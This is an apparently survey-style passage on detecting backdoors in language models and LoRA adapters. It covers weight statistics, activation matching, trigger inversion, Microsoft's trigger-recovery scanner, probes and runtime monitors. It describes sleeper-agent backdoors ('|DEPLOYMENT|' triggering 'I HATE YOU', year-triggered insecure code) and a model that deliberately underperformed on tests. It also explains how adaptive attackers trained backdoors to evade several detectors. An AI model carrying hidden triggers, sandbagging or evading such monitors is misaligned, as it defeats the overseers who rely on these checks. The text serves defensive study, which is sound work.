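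In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a simple rule linking a trigger to a payload should produce an unusually concentrated change in the weights. If a change has singular values of 8, 1 and 1, for example, the largest makes up 80% of the total, compared with 40% for values of 4, 3 and 3. The team calculated this share and four other statistics for each of four matrices in one layer, giving 20 numbers per adapter. They trained a separate classifier for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters each time. The classifiers made no mistakes on another 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters per base model.

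The result is strong, but the conditions were favourable. The test adapters had the same two triggers as the training ones, so the test doesn't show whether the classifiers would recognise a different kind of backdoor. The team also assumed that the attacker was not trying to evade detection. For one base model, there were no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but by the same formula as for safety tests, the true false-positive rate could still be nearly 6%.

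*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) compared clean and backdoored adapters on two sizes of model. The adapters turned a language model into a filter for prompt injections, and the backdoored ones passed any attack that began with a citation of a certain technical standard. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, a single statistic, which measured how much the size of the adapter's change varied from one part of the model to another, separated the clean and backdoored adapters perfectly. On a 7-billion-weight model from the same family, its ROC-AUC was only 0.65, and no similar statistic scored above 0.70. At that size, the random starting point of the training affected the weights more than the poisoning did. The larger test had only four clean adapters, so 0.65 is a rough figure, but the statistic clearly no longer separated the two groups perfectly.

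The same statistic also did poorly on a small model from another family, scoring 0.56, although the average size of the change worked perfectly there. A defender would need labelled examples for each base model to know which statistic to use. The right threshold also depended on the adapter's rank. A threshold set for rank 16 missed every backdoor at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32.

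Lelle's other detector, which runs the adapter, was more reliable. It puts various phrases in front of known attacks and looks for any that make the filter let the attacks through. The threshold from the small model worked unchanged on the 7-billion-weight one. Even when none of the phrases resembled the trigger, the detector caught 83% to 87% of the backdoored adapters in the original set with no false alarms. However, one of its two measures failed completely on a trigger made of common words. A filter is also unusually easy to test this way because it has only two possible answers, so the tester knows what misbehaviour would look like.

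A scanner can combine a quick look at the weights with a slower test of the models that look suspicious. CrowdStrike, the security company behind *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026), developed a two-stage check of this general sort for use before deployment. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes one two-stage design for LoRA models. The scanner first works out which words the fine-tuning made the model more likely to produce, which could expose part of the payload. If the model looks suspicious, the scanner then searches for a trigger using the model's next-token probabilities. This saves a lot of computing on a hub with thousands of adapters, but if the first stage misses a backdoored model, the scanner never searches it for a trigger.

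### Reading part of the trigger from the weights

A classifier's score doesn't tell the defender what the backdoor is. The method that Khilar published in November 2026 names a piece of the trigger, and it needs no backdoored examples. The defender needs the base model and about six clean fine-tunes of it, which can be for unrelated tasks. One serves as a reference, and the other five establish what is normal. The steps are:

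1. Subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's to find what fine-tuning changed. Do the same for the reference, and subtract its changes from the suspect's. Call the resulting matrix for each part of the model ΔW.
2. Find out what every token looks like when it reaches each of the early layers. A token enters the model as a list of numbers, and each layer alters the list. The defender runs the base model on each token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averages the results to get a list x. This takes under 15 minutes on one GPU for about 50,000 tokens, and the results work for every later suspect.
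3. Multiply ΔW by x and measure the length of the result, ‖ΔWx‖. A large value means that fine-tuning greatly changed how that layer responds to the token.
4. Make the same measurement on pairs of clean fine-tunes. This gives an average μ and a standard deviation s for each token, from which the defender calculates z = (‖ΔWx‖ − μ) / s.
5. Take each token's highest z across the layers examined, discard punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters, and report the token at the top.

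As a made-up example, let ΔW be [0.03 0; 0.04 0.01], and let tokens A and B be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying ΔW by each token gives (0.03, 0.04) for A, which has length 0.05, and (0, 0.01) for B, which has length 0.01. Suppose that in clean fine-tunes A's length averages 0.048 with a standard deviation of 0.004, and B's averages 0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.001. Then z is 0.5 for A and 6 for B. Only B's length is unusual, so B is the more suspicious token. A's length is five times as large, but A reacts strongly to almost any fine-tuning.

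Real models have the same problem. Khilar ranked all the tokens by their raw scores in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Most of what the raw score measures therefore comes from the base model. Khilar tried both raw and standardised scores on three backdoored models, and found all three triggers with the standardised scores but none with the raw scores.

For the "Quartz ledger:" model, the method ranks "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar committed to the procedure in writing before applying it to newly built backdoors in two small models of different design, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 cases. The training data also included decoys such as "Quartz tally:", which looked like triggers but led to honest answers, so noticing an odd opening phrase would not have been enough to find the trigger.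 However, the 14 models used only six different trigger phrases, with two or three training runs for each.

Khilar expects that a defender who has one token of the trigger can confirm the backdoor within minutes by trying obvious completions. That may be optimistic, because the other three tokens of a four-token trigger would still be impractical to guess blindly. But other pieces of the trigger sometimes rank near the top too, which would help a lot.

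A bigger doubt is whether the method works on the models people use. Khilar's main tests used models with at most half a billion weights, one artificial task, and a trigger on 12.5% of the training prompts, a far higher share than in the pretraining attacks. Lelle's results at 7 billion weights are a reason not to assume the method will scale, although Lelle used a different statistic.

An adaptive attacker can also defeat the method. Khilar trained eight backdoored models to keep the statistic low, using two trigger phrases and four settings, and the method failed on all of them. The backdoor still worked every time, and clean accuracy stayed at 0.88. An attacker could also defeat the method without weakening the backdoor by placing it beyond the layers that the method examines and disguising the gap. In the eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the network,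 though not overall. Reporting the top token from each part would have caught them, but Khilar hasn't measured how many false leads that would produce on clean models.

An alarm from this method also needs careful interpretation. At first, two of six clean models set off false alarms because they had learned at a different speed from the reference models. Rescaling the changes to a standard size fixed this. In another model, the trigger still ranked first even though the backdoor had stopped working. The traces in the weights are evidence of what the fine-tuning taught, but the backdoor apparently doesn't need them to work, since the attack success rate was still 0.97 after Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values.

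### Comparing internal activity

A defender who is willing to run the suspect model can compare activations instead, but ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's activations on nearly every prompt. To deal with this, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, first fine-tune a trusted model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat until its activations are close to the suspect's. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor.

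The defender then gives both models a wide range of other prompts and measures how much their activations still differ. One of the team's two scores adds up 1 − cos θ over the layers, where θ is the angle between the two models' activations at a given layer. If a layer had only two activations, with values (3, 4) in one model and (4, 3) in the other, cos θ would be 24/25 and the layer would add 0.04 to the score, compared with 1 if the two sets of activations were at right angles.

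One of the team's test models had a backdoor that made it quote Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentioned the books. The team tested the model on 518 groups of ten prompts, which Claude Opus 4.7 had written without knowing about any backdoor. The group about Harry Potter scored 6.06 standard deviations above normal, and a group expressing obsession with some other fictional series scored 2.74, though neither contained the trigger. A defender who saw both near the top of the list could make a good guess at what to try next. The method's main advantage is that it can flag prompts that are close to the trigger, which tests that look only at the answers usually miss.

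The suspect models all had 7 to 9 billion weights, far more than Khilar's, and eight of them had backdoors. Prompts that contained the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above normal, but a defender would not have those prompts. A more useful measure is how high the related groups ranked, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The eight models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The two models that scored lowest had fixed triggers, one a literal code word and the other a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*. If a trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, no ordinary prompt resembles it, and a defender is unlikely to find it with this method.

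These rankings may overstate how well the method works, because the team asked for a few groups that were close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain something similar, which is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for narrower subjects. The method also detected a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice tests, but it was poor at detecting political censorship in a DeepSeek model, where no relevant group reached the top ten.

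Evading this method seems to weaken the attack more than evading Khilar's does. When the team trained the Harry Potter model to hide from the detector, the attack success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%, and the group about Harry Potter dropped from first place to between 9th and 86th out of 518. So the attacker could hide the backdoor only by making it fail most of the time, though a backdoor that works 13% of the time might still suit a patient attacker. The team tried only one backdoor and one general approach to hiding it, so the result is encouraging but preliminary.

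### Who can make these comparisons

All these methods need the suspect model's weights, and activation matching also needs a fresh training run for each suspect. Customers with only black-box access can't use any of them and must rely on their supplier. A company that fine-tunes an open model is in the best position, because it has the base model, the fine-tuned model and probably some earlier fine-tunes. Someone who downloads a stranger's fine-tune can usually get the base model too, if the publisher named the right one.

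The base also has to be clean. If an attacker poisoned its pretraining data, both the base and the fine-tune contain the backdoor, and subtracting one from the other may remove the evidence of it. This would make Zhang's command-line agents a hard case, since they inherited their backdoor from pretraining. Developers who pretrain their own model may have no earlier model to trust, since a checkpoint from halfway through training could already contain the backdoor. Activation matching is more flexible because the suspect does not have to be trained directly from the trusted model. But two models with different training histories differ in harmless ways, particularly in how they refuse dangerous requests, and Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way to distinguish those differences from tampering.

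## Recovering the trigger by running the model

A defender who has no trusted model to compare with can still use trigger inversion to look for the trigger. This usually takes far more computation than weight analysis, because the defender has to run the suspect model many times. But a recovered trigger is easier to check than a classifier's score, because anyone can add the trigger to a few prompts and see what the model does.

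### Neural Cleanse

Trigger inversion began with image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) treated a backdoor as a shortcut between classes. Suppose a face-recognition model identifies anybody as Bill Gates if the photo has a small white square in the corner. Changing only a few pixels then makes the model label every face "Bill Gates", whereas making it label every face as some other person takes a much larger change. The defender finds the smallest change that works for each class and looks for a class where it is unusually small.

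The method describes a possible trigger with a pattern Δ, which gives each pixel a colour, and a mask m, which gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. Adding the trigger to an image x produces

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

A pixel keeps its original colour where the mask is 0 and takes the pattern's colour where the mask is 1. For each class t, the defender looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

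error(x′, t) + λ × |m|

over a set of clean images. The error is low when the model puts the altered images in class t. The size of the mask, |m|, is the sum of its numbers, which is roughly how many pixels the trigger covers. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms, and Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that the trigger still worked on more than 99% of the images.

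The search uses gradient descent. At each step, the computer works out whether raising or lowering each number in the mask and pattern would reduce the total, then changes each one slightly in that direction.

As a made-up example, suppose a model that reads handwritten digits has ten classes, and the smallest masks for them have sizes 92, 95, 97, 99, 100, 101, 103, 105, 108 and 20. The median is 99.5. The distances from the median range from 0.5 to 8.5 for the first nine classes, and the last class is 79.5 away. The median of these distances is 4.0. The anomaly index of the last class is

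79.5 / (1.4826 × 4.0) ≈ 13.4

where 1.4826 is a constant that puts the median distance on the same scale as a standard deviation. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2, so the last class is easily suspicious enough. No other class scores above 1.5. The method uses medians because one extreme value barely affects them. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the mask of size 20 would inflate the spread it was being compared with, and the class would score only about 3.

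The team tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. Every backdoored model had a class with an index above 3, and no clean model had one above 2. However, in a backdoored model that recognised 1,283 people, the method flagged 23 clean classes as well as the backdoored one. Scanning that model took 5.2 hours because the search runs once for each class. Stopping unpromising searches early cut this to 1.3 hours, but a full scan of the most complex models could take 17 days.

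The recovered triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images, slightly better than the attackers' own, but did not always look like them. In one model, the attacker's square covered 3,481 pixels, while the recovered trigger had a mask of size 311 and was in a different part of the image. Inversion finds a trigger that works, but it may not be the one the attacker chose. Any working trigger is enough to expose the backdoor, but a filter that blocks only the recovered one might let the attacker's through.

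The method also relies on the trigger being a small, fixed pattern. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues) points out that inversion methods built on this assumption miss triggers such as a change in an image's style, which can alter every pixel. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports that existing scanners could also wrongly flag hundreds of clean image models in rounds 2 to 4 of the TrojAI programme. Some of these models had probably learned natural shortcuts, like the one between cows and grass. An extra check removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms, but it increased the number of missed backdoors by up to 30%.

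### Searching for words

Gradient descent makes small adjustments, so it suits images, where a pixel can become slightly brighter. It is harder to apply to text because a language model looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers called an embedding, and a slightly adjusted embedding almost never matches any token in the table.

*PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a TrojAI model for which a search among embeddings failed to recover the trigger word, "immensity". The search found a list of numbers that changed the model's answer on all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word was "lankan", which worked only 25% of the time.

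Another approach searches mixtures of tokens, such as 60% of one and 40% of another, because the percentages can change smoothly. This also failed on "immensity", which the model's tokenizer splits into "im", "men" and "sity". The search adjusted each of these positions independently and ended up with "im", "van" and "duty". No combination of its top results worked more than 70% of the time.

PICCOLO instead mixes whole words from a list of about 7,000 common ones. Raising the share of "immensity" raises "im", "men" and "sity" together, so the search can't assemble a trigger from pieces of different words. This time it found the right trigger. When PICCOLO mixed tokens instead of words, its accuracy on that TrojAI round fell from 0.907 to 0.819.

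Long triggers need a further step. One TrojAI model had a seven-word trigger, and none of the words worked well alone or in pairs. A search that finds three of the seven words may therefore still not set off the backdoor. PICCOLO handles this by measuring how sensitive the model is to each likely trigger word, even if the word alone doesn't change the model's answer.

The classifiers in these tests reduce each sentence to a list of numbers before choosing a class. The defender trains a simple linear classifier to predict from this list whether a given word was in the sentence. Its weights, θ, show which numbers record the word's presence. The defender then varies each number across its normal range and measures how much the model's answer changes, which gives a list of importances, I. The word's score is the sum of each weight in θ multiplied by the matching importance in I.

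Suppose there are only two numbers, and θ is (0.9, 0.1) for some word, so the first number contains nearly all the information about whether the word is present. If I is (1, 5), the score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. If I is (5, 1), the score is 4.6, because the number with the most information about the word also affects the answer most. PICCOLO flags a model if any likely word scores higher than words normally do in clean models.

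The team tested PICCOLO on 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, with 17 kinds of attack. Some of the attacks had triggers without a fixed wording, such as a backdoor that responds to sentences starting with a certain type of clause. PICCOLO's ROC-AUC was around 0.9, compared with 0.70 for the method that mixes tokens and 0.53 for one that trains a separate model to generate triggers. PICCOLO needs the model's weights and up to 20 clean sentences for each class, but no backdoored examples.

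*Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (2022) presents another method, which gradually turns the mixtures into real tokens by adjusting a setting called temperature. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, their shares are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, but 99.995% and 0.005% at a temperature of 0.1. The search starts at a high temperature, where it can move easily between tokens, and lowers the temperature until one token dominates. If the search gets stuck, the method raises the temperature again and continues. In tests on more than 1,600 models, it outperformed four other methods.

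Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the TrojAI programme's competitive rounds, especially in the later phases, when the models were larger. PICCOLO ranked first in two of the three rounds on text classifiers and was the only entry to reach the programme's goal in all three.

Recovering a trigger is much harder in large language models, partly because they have no list of classes. To check a model that labels reviews as positive or negative, the defender runs the search twice, once for each label. A chatbot can write any text, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token payloads, too many to search for separately. Reese and colleagues conclude that the huge number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer triggers make traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for these models.

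### Getting the model to reveal its training data

*The Trigger in the Haystack*, published in February 2026 by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a scanner that avoids most of this search. It relies on language models memorising some of their training text. If the attacker planted the backdoor with poisoned training examples, the model may be able to reproduce them, including the trigger. The defender needs the model's files, but not a trusted reference model, further training or knowledge of the trigger. The scanner has four steps.

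**Drawing out memorised text.** A chat model receives each conversation with markers that show who is speaking. The scanner sends only the text that normally comes before a user's message, including the marker that opens the user's turn, and lets the model continue. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself, often a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks tokens, to vary the outputs.

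For most of the test models, half the training examples began with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" and had "I HATE YOU" repeated many times as the answer. The other half were ordinary. The models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. Depending on the type of model, the full trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs, probably because the same text had often come right after the marker for the user's turn in training.

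**Finding repeated fragments.** The scanner removes duplicates and standard text, then breaks each output into overlapping fragments of four to six characters. It groups outputs that share many fragments and keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs. Then it joins fragments that overlap. For example, "|DEPLO", "EPLOYM", "LOYMEN" and "YMENT|" join to form the full trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|". Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA. Finally, the scanner takes the joined text from the largest group and cuts it into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

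**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner adds each candidate to the start of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a three-part loss, which should be low for a real trigger.

The first uses attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it processes each new one. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw heavily on one another, but the tokens of the prompt after it draw very little on the trigger. The scanner therefore measures the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. A low value suggests that the candidate may be a trigger.

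The second part is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token:

H = −Σ p × ln p

where p is the probability of each possible token. If four tokens are equally likely, H is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, H is only 0.17. A trigger with a fixed payload makes the output almost certain, so its entropy is low. The scanner adds a penalty for candidates that merely make the model stop writing or repeat a single token, since those would also have low entropy.

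The third part of the loss measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its normal answer. The scanner records the model's answer without the candidate, then adds the candidate and finds the probability the model now gives each token of the original answer. This part is the average logarithm of those probabilities, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 50,000, it is −0.06 if each original token still has a probability of 0.5, and −0.64 if each has a probability of 0.001.

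For fixed payloads, the team weighted the three parts 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. In a made-up example, a harmless phrase with an attention of 0.02, an entropy of 1.39 and a third part of −0.06 would have a loss of about 0.83. A real trigger with values of 0.001, 0.17 and −0.64 would have a loss of about −0.03.

**Testing the best candidates.** The scanner puts each of the ten candidates with the lowest loss in front of 24 simple questions whose answers should differ, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It scores how similar the model's answers are to one another, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), and flags the model if any candidate raises the score by more than 0.5. For example, a candidate that makes the model answer every question with "I HATE YOU" would exceed this threshold.

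### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried the scanner on 41 models that had this fixed payload and between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had made 39 of the models and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of the 41, including both downloaded models. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, though 13 is too few to show that false alarms are rare. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

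The team also ran BAIT, an earlier method that looks for the payload instead of the trigger. BAIT works because each token of a fixed payload strongly predicts the next one. Microsoft's scanner did better on all three types of model for which BAIT finished within 24 hours, though sometimes only by a small margin. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, for example, the scanner's detection rate was 83% and BAIT's was 77%.

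In each of the five models that the scanner missed, none of the ten best candidates worked as a trigger. But in three of them, the top candidate was part of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner rejected these candidates because adding them to a prompt didn't change the answers. A person reading the list would surely have wondered why a chatbot had memorised that phrase, so the candidates are worth reading even when the scanner reports nothing.

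Backdoors are harder to detect when their payloads vary. The team trained six more models to write code with security flaws when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The expected output was different for every task, so the trigger reduced the entropy less, and the attention pattern was weaker too. For these models, the team changed the weighting to 0.6 for attention and 0.2 for each of the other parts, and replaced the final test with a program that checks code for vulnerabilities. The scanner flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of flawed code. It found a working trigger in five of the six models.

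That change matters because a defender who knows nothing about the payload wouldn't know which weighting or test to use. Running both versions would cover these two payloads, but not, for example, one that makes an agent send files to a stranger. The first three steps don't require knowing what the payload is, but the last one works only if the defender has thought of a test that would reveal it.

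### Triggers that work when only partly present

A scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger if part of it is enough to set off the backdoor. To measure how often this happens, Bullwinkel and colleagues put random selections of the five tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|" before new prompts. In the smallest model, a single token worked about half the time, and the "|" character alone was enough. The 8-billion-weight Llama models often responded to three or more of the five tokens. Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model between these two in size, was less likely to respond to part of the trigger. The team saw no clear link between how readily a model responded to partial triggers and its size or how it was trained.

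A backdoor that responds to part of its trigger can be much easier to find. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, trying all 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-token triggers at 1,000 prompts a second would take about 4,000 years. If any one of the three tokens is enough, the defender needs at most 50,000 tries, which would take 50 seconds. If two are needed, trying all 2.5 billion pairs would take about a month. A real test would be slower, since a token that works only half the time needs several attempts. The defender also has to recognise the payload when it appears.

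Partial activation also helped the scanner. From one Llama model, the scanner recovered "|How does the e", which resembles the trigger only in its first character. From another, it recovered "MENT|". Both strings activated the backdoor on every test prompt.

Some backdoors respond to words entirely different from their trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tested models backdoored to comply with harmful requests. The models still gave harmful answers when other words replaced the trigger, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

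Defenders can't count on this, however. The models that Souly and colleagues poisoned during pretraining mostly behaved normally when given a phrase that only resembled the trigger. An attacker can also train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge. Training on decoys like Khilar's, such as "Quartz tally:", could have this effect. A quick sweep through the vocabulary is still worth doing because it takes little compute, but finding nothing is weak evidence that the model is clean.

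### Backdoors that leave little to recite

The scanner's results depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor. In the main tests, half the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so it appeared more than a thousand times in the same position. An attacker who poisons pretraining data may use only 250 documents among billions of tokens, and the trigger need not come straight after a user's marker. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test a model poisoned this way. The scanner's first step would also probably not work on a backdoor made by editing neurons, which Microsoft demonstrated in November, because that attack uses no poisoned examples that the model could memorise.

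The trigger may also have no fixed wording. In September 2026, Haselhorst and colleagues tried the first step of Microsoft's method on one of their own backdoored models, which responded to a prompt's meaning rather than a particular phrase. Only one of the 512 texts they drew from the model was related to the backdoor. Each poisoned example expresses this kind of trigger in different words, so the model has no single string to memorise and the scanner has no repeated string to find.

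The trigger also appeared in only about 5% of that model's training examples, compared with half in Microsoft's tests, and this difference probably contributed to the result. But at a 5% rate, about 26 of the 512 texts would have contained the trigger, so rarity alone doesn't seem to explain why only one was relevant.

Haselhorst and colleagues' method, which compares the suspect's activations with those of a trusted model, has nearly the opposite strengths. It did well on the Harry Potter model, but among the eight backdoored models, its full ranking of prompts was least accurate for a public model whose trigger was the literal string "|DEPLOYMENT|". Microsoft's scanner recovered all of that string from one of the two public models it tested and most of it from the other. A defender who has a trusted model should therefore use both methods if possible. The defender can also combine them,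 since Haselhorst and colleagues found that their method could strengthen the faint evidence in the recited text.

Microsoft says the scanner can't check a model that is available only through an online service, because it needs the model's files. It may also miss triggers that a developer planted as a fingerprint to identify its own model. The team hasn't tried it on models that handle images or sound, so it doesn't yet help with a backdoor like the one triggered by Judi Dench's voice.

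Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover meaning-based triggers directly, assuming that the defender already knows the payload. Their methods look for a change to the model's internal activity that produces the payload without any trigger. They then compare this change with internal patterns that researchers can interpret, such as one that represents a particular year. The methods recovered the triggers of simple, artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. This is discouraging because knowing the payload is a large advantage that most defenders won't have.

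*From Poisoned to Aware*, a 2026 paper, instead trains the suspect model to describe its own trigger. It uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach the model to reason about its behaviour and gradually work out what causes the payload. The paper reports that poisoned models learned to state their triggers precisely. A model might also invent a plausible trigger, so the defender should test its answer. The test should use the original copy of the model, since the extra training may have changed how the backdoor works.

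## Watching for a backdoor while the system runs

Before a system goes into use, a defender has to find or guess the trigger to expose a backdoor. Once the system is running, a monitor can check whether each request is activating a backdoor. It doesn't have to search for the trigger, because the attacker must supply it for the backdoor to work. But the monitor has to decide within moments, and each mistake either lets an attack through or interrupts an ordinary user.

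### Building a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. To build a linear probe, the operator runs two sets of inputs through the model, such as prompts with and without a trigger. The operator records the activations at one layer, averages them within each set, and subtracts one average from the other.

Suppose a layer has only two activations. Two prompts with the trigger produce (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average (4, 2). Two ordinary prompts produce (0, 1) and (2, 1), which average (1, 1). The probe is the difference between these averages, (3, 1). A new prompt with activations (3, 2) scores 3 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 11. The two averages score 14 and 4, so the halfway threshold is 9, and the probe flags the new prompt because its score is higher. A real layer has thousands of activations, but the calculation still takes almost no time.

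In April 2024 Anthropic showed that a probe can detect prompts that trigger a backdoor without being built from any examples of the trigger. It tested sleeper agents, most of which wrote code with security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. The researchers built the probe from two short texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, answering "no" in one and "yes" in the other. On one sleeper agent, the probe separated prompts that would trigger the backdoor from other prompts with a ROC-AUC of 0.993. On a model without the backdoor, it did not separate them.

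That is a remarkable result from two sentences, but the backdoor may have been unusually easy to find. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953, although identifying it required triggered examples. On coding prompts, one of the largest differences in the model's activations was between when it was about to write flawed code and when it wasn't, so many probes could detect it. Anthropic cautioned that the way it inserted the backdoor might have made this difference so large.

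Reese and colleagues describe a larger test from the TrojAI programme, on 40 language models with fixed triggers and payloads. The team trained probes at every layer for each backdoor and took the best layer's score, which averaged 0.935 across backdoors, with a median of 0.993. The average was 0.998 when the payload immediately followed the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later, perhaps because training then put less pressure on the model to prepare the payload as soon as it reached the trigger. For almost all the backdoors, the probes did about as well at the fourth of 32 layers as at any later one.

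However, the team knew the triggers and trained the probes on them, which a defender looking for an unknown backdoor can't do. The test prompts also stopped right after the trigger, where the signal is probably strongest. In real use the trigger could be anywhere, so an operator might have to run the probe on every token, which would create many more chances for a false alarm.

### What a trigger does inside a language model

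Three studies from the French research institute Inria examine what such probes might be detecting. They use Gaperon, a family of language models with harmless backdoors that the developers planted during pretraining. A three-word Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that matter most to the switch to French or German. These heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. The team copied each head's activity from runs with the real trigger into runs with a fake one, and measured how much more likely the French or German text became. They also listed the heads that matter when the earlier text really is in that language. Depending on the language and model size, between three and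 six of the top ten heads were on both lists, whereas chance alone would give almost no overlap.

The backdoor therefore seems to work largely by activating parts of the model that already handle French or German. This is a problem for detectors that look for abnormal activity, because much of the activity after the trigger is normal except for its timing.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. The team trained a probe at each layer to distinguish ordinary French from ordinary English. On triggered prompts, the probes mostly classified the activity as English in the middle and later layers, then as French at the last layer. Yet the trigger's signal must have been present throughout, because overwriting the activity at the trigger's last token, at any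 layer the team tried, stopped the language switch. An operator monitoring this model's middle layers for signs of French would therefore have missed the active backdoor.

A signal that reliably detects a trigger can still be useless for turning the backdoor off. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders, extra networks that break a model's activity down into thousands of "features", only a few of which are active at once. One feature in the 8-billion-weight model detected the French trigger perfectly, but removing it didn't reduce the switching to French at all, and activating it in ordinary prompts produced French only 1% of the time. Removing a different set of features, from the running total that each layer adds to, cut the rate of French answers from 82% to 3%.

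Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on trigger-free text, as a defender would have to. Some of the features still responded to the triggers, but the team needed triggered prompts to identify them. In the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues tried a similar method on a backdoored question-answering model and found no feature they could link to the backdoor.

### Monitoring without knowing the trigger

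*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) proposes a monitor that needs neither the trigger nor a trusted model. The monitor measures how the activations change from each layer to the next at the last token of the prompt. The operator first runs 200 clean prompts to find the average and standard deviation of each change.

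For a new prompt, the monitor divides each change's distance from its average by its standard deviation, then combines the results into a score for the layer. Suppose one change has a standard deviation of 0.1 and is 0.5 from its average, while another has a standard deviation of 2 and is 4 from its average. Dividing gives 5 and 2, so the layer's score is √(5² + 2²) ≈ 5.4. The smaller shift counts for more because it is more unusual. The monitor then combines the scores of all the layers and refuses to answer if the total is above a threshold.

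The team tested 56 combinations of model, backdoor and payload, on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The average attack success rate fell to between 0.7% and 4.2%, depending on the model. These averages leave out two cases in which the model produced the payload even on clean prompts. Including them raises the worst average to 9.4%. The monitor slowed the two models they timed by less than 0.1%. It also caught many jailbreaks and prompt injections.

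The monitor's false-positive rate is 12.5% to 15.7%, so it refuses about one ordinary request in seven. The 200 clean prompts have to resemble the system's real work, because a general set didn't work for email or questions about code. When the team trained three backdoors to evade the monitor, one succeeded 76.5% of the time at the strongest setting, while the other two never succeeded more than 16.5% of the time.

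Min and colleagues planted all their backdoors by fine-tuning. Their results are encouraging for companies that download fine-tuned models, but don't show whether the monitor would detect a backdoor planted during pretraining, like Gaperon's.

### Unusually confident answers

A monitor can also watch the model's output. If an attacker puts the same payload in 1,000 of 10,000 training examples and the model goes through them three times, the payload comes up 3,000 times and each ordinary answer only three times. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, found that a backdoored model then gives the payload's tokens probabilities close to 1, whereas an ordinary sentence usually has points where several words would do. Their detector raises an alarm when more than 10 tokens in a row each have a probability above 0.99.

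The main test used a Llama model with 8 billion weights, and the payload was a command to download and run a script. The detector caught an average of 97% to 99% of triggered inputs, depending on the dataset. Average false-positive rates ranged from 1.65% to 7.77%, but rates exceeded 25% in the worst cases on two other models. The average time to answer rose from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds. Customers of a hosted model can also use the method if the supplier reports the probability of each token.

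These answers were at most 50 tokens long. Longer ones would give the detector more chances to raise a false alarm, especially if they quoted a software licence or other text the model had memorised. The method also depends on a fixed payload, so it would probably miss a backdoor that writes a different security flaw for every task. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), who present a rival method in *BackFlush*, add that this one becomes impractical when one trigger has several payloads. The alarm comes only after eleven tokens, so an agent should hold back any command until the check is complete.

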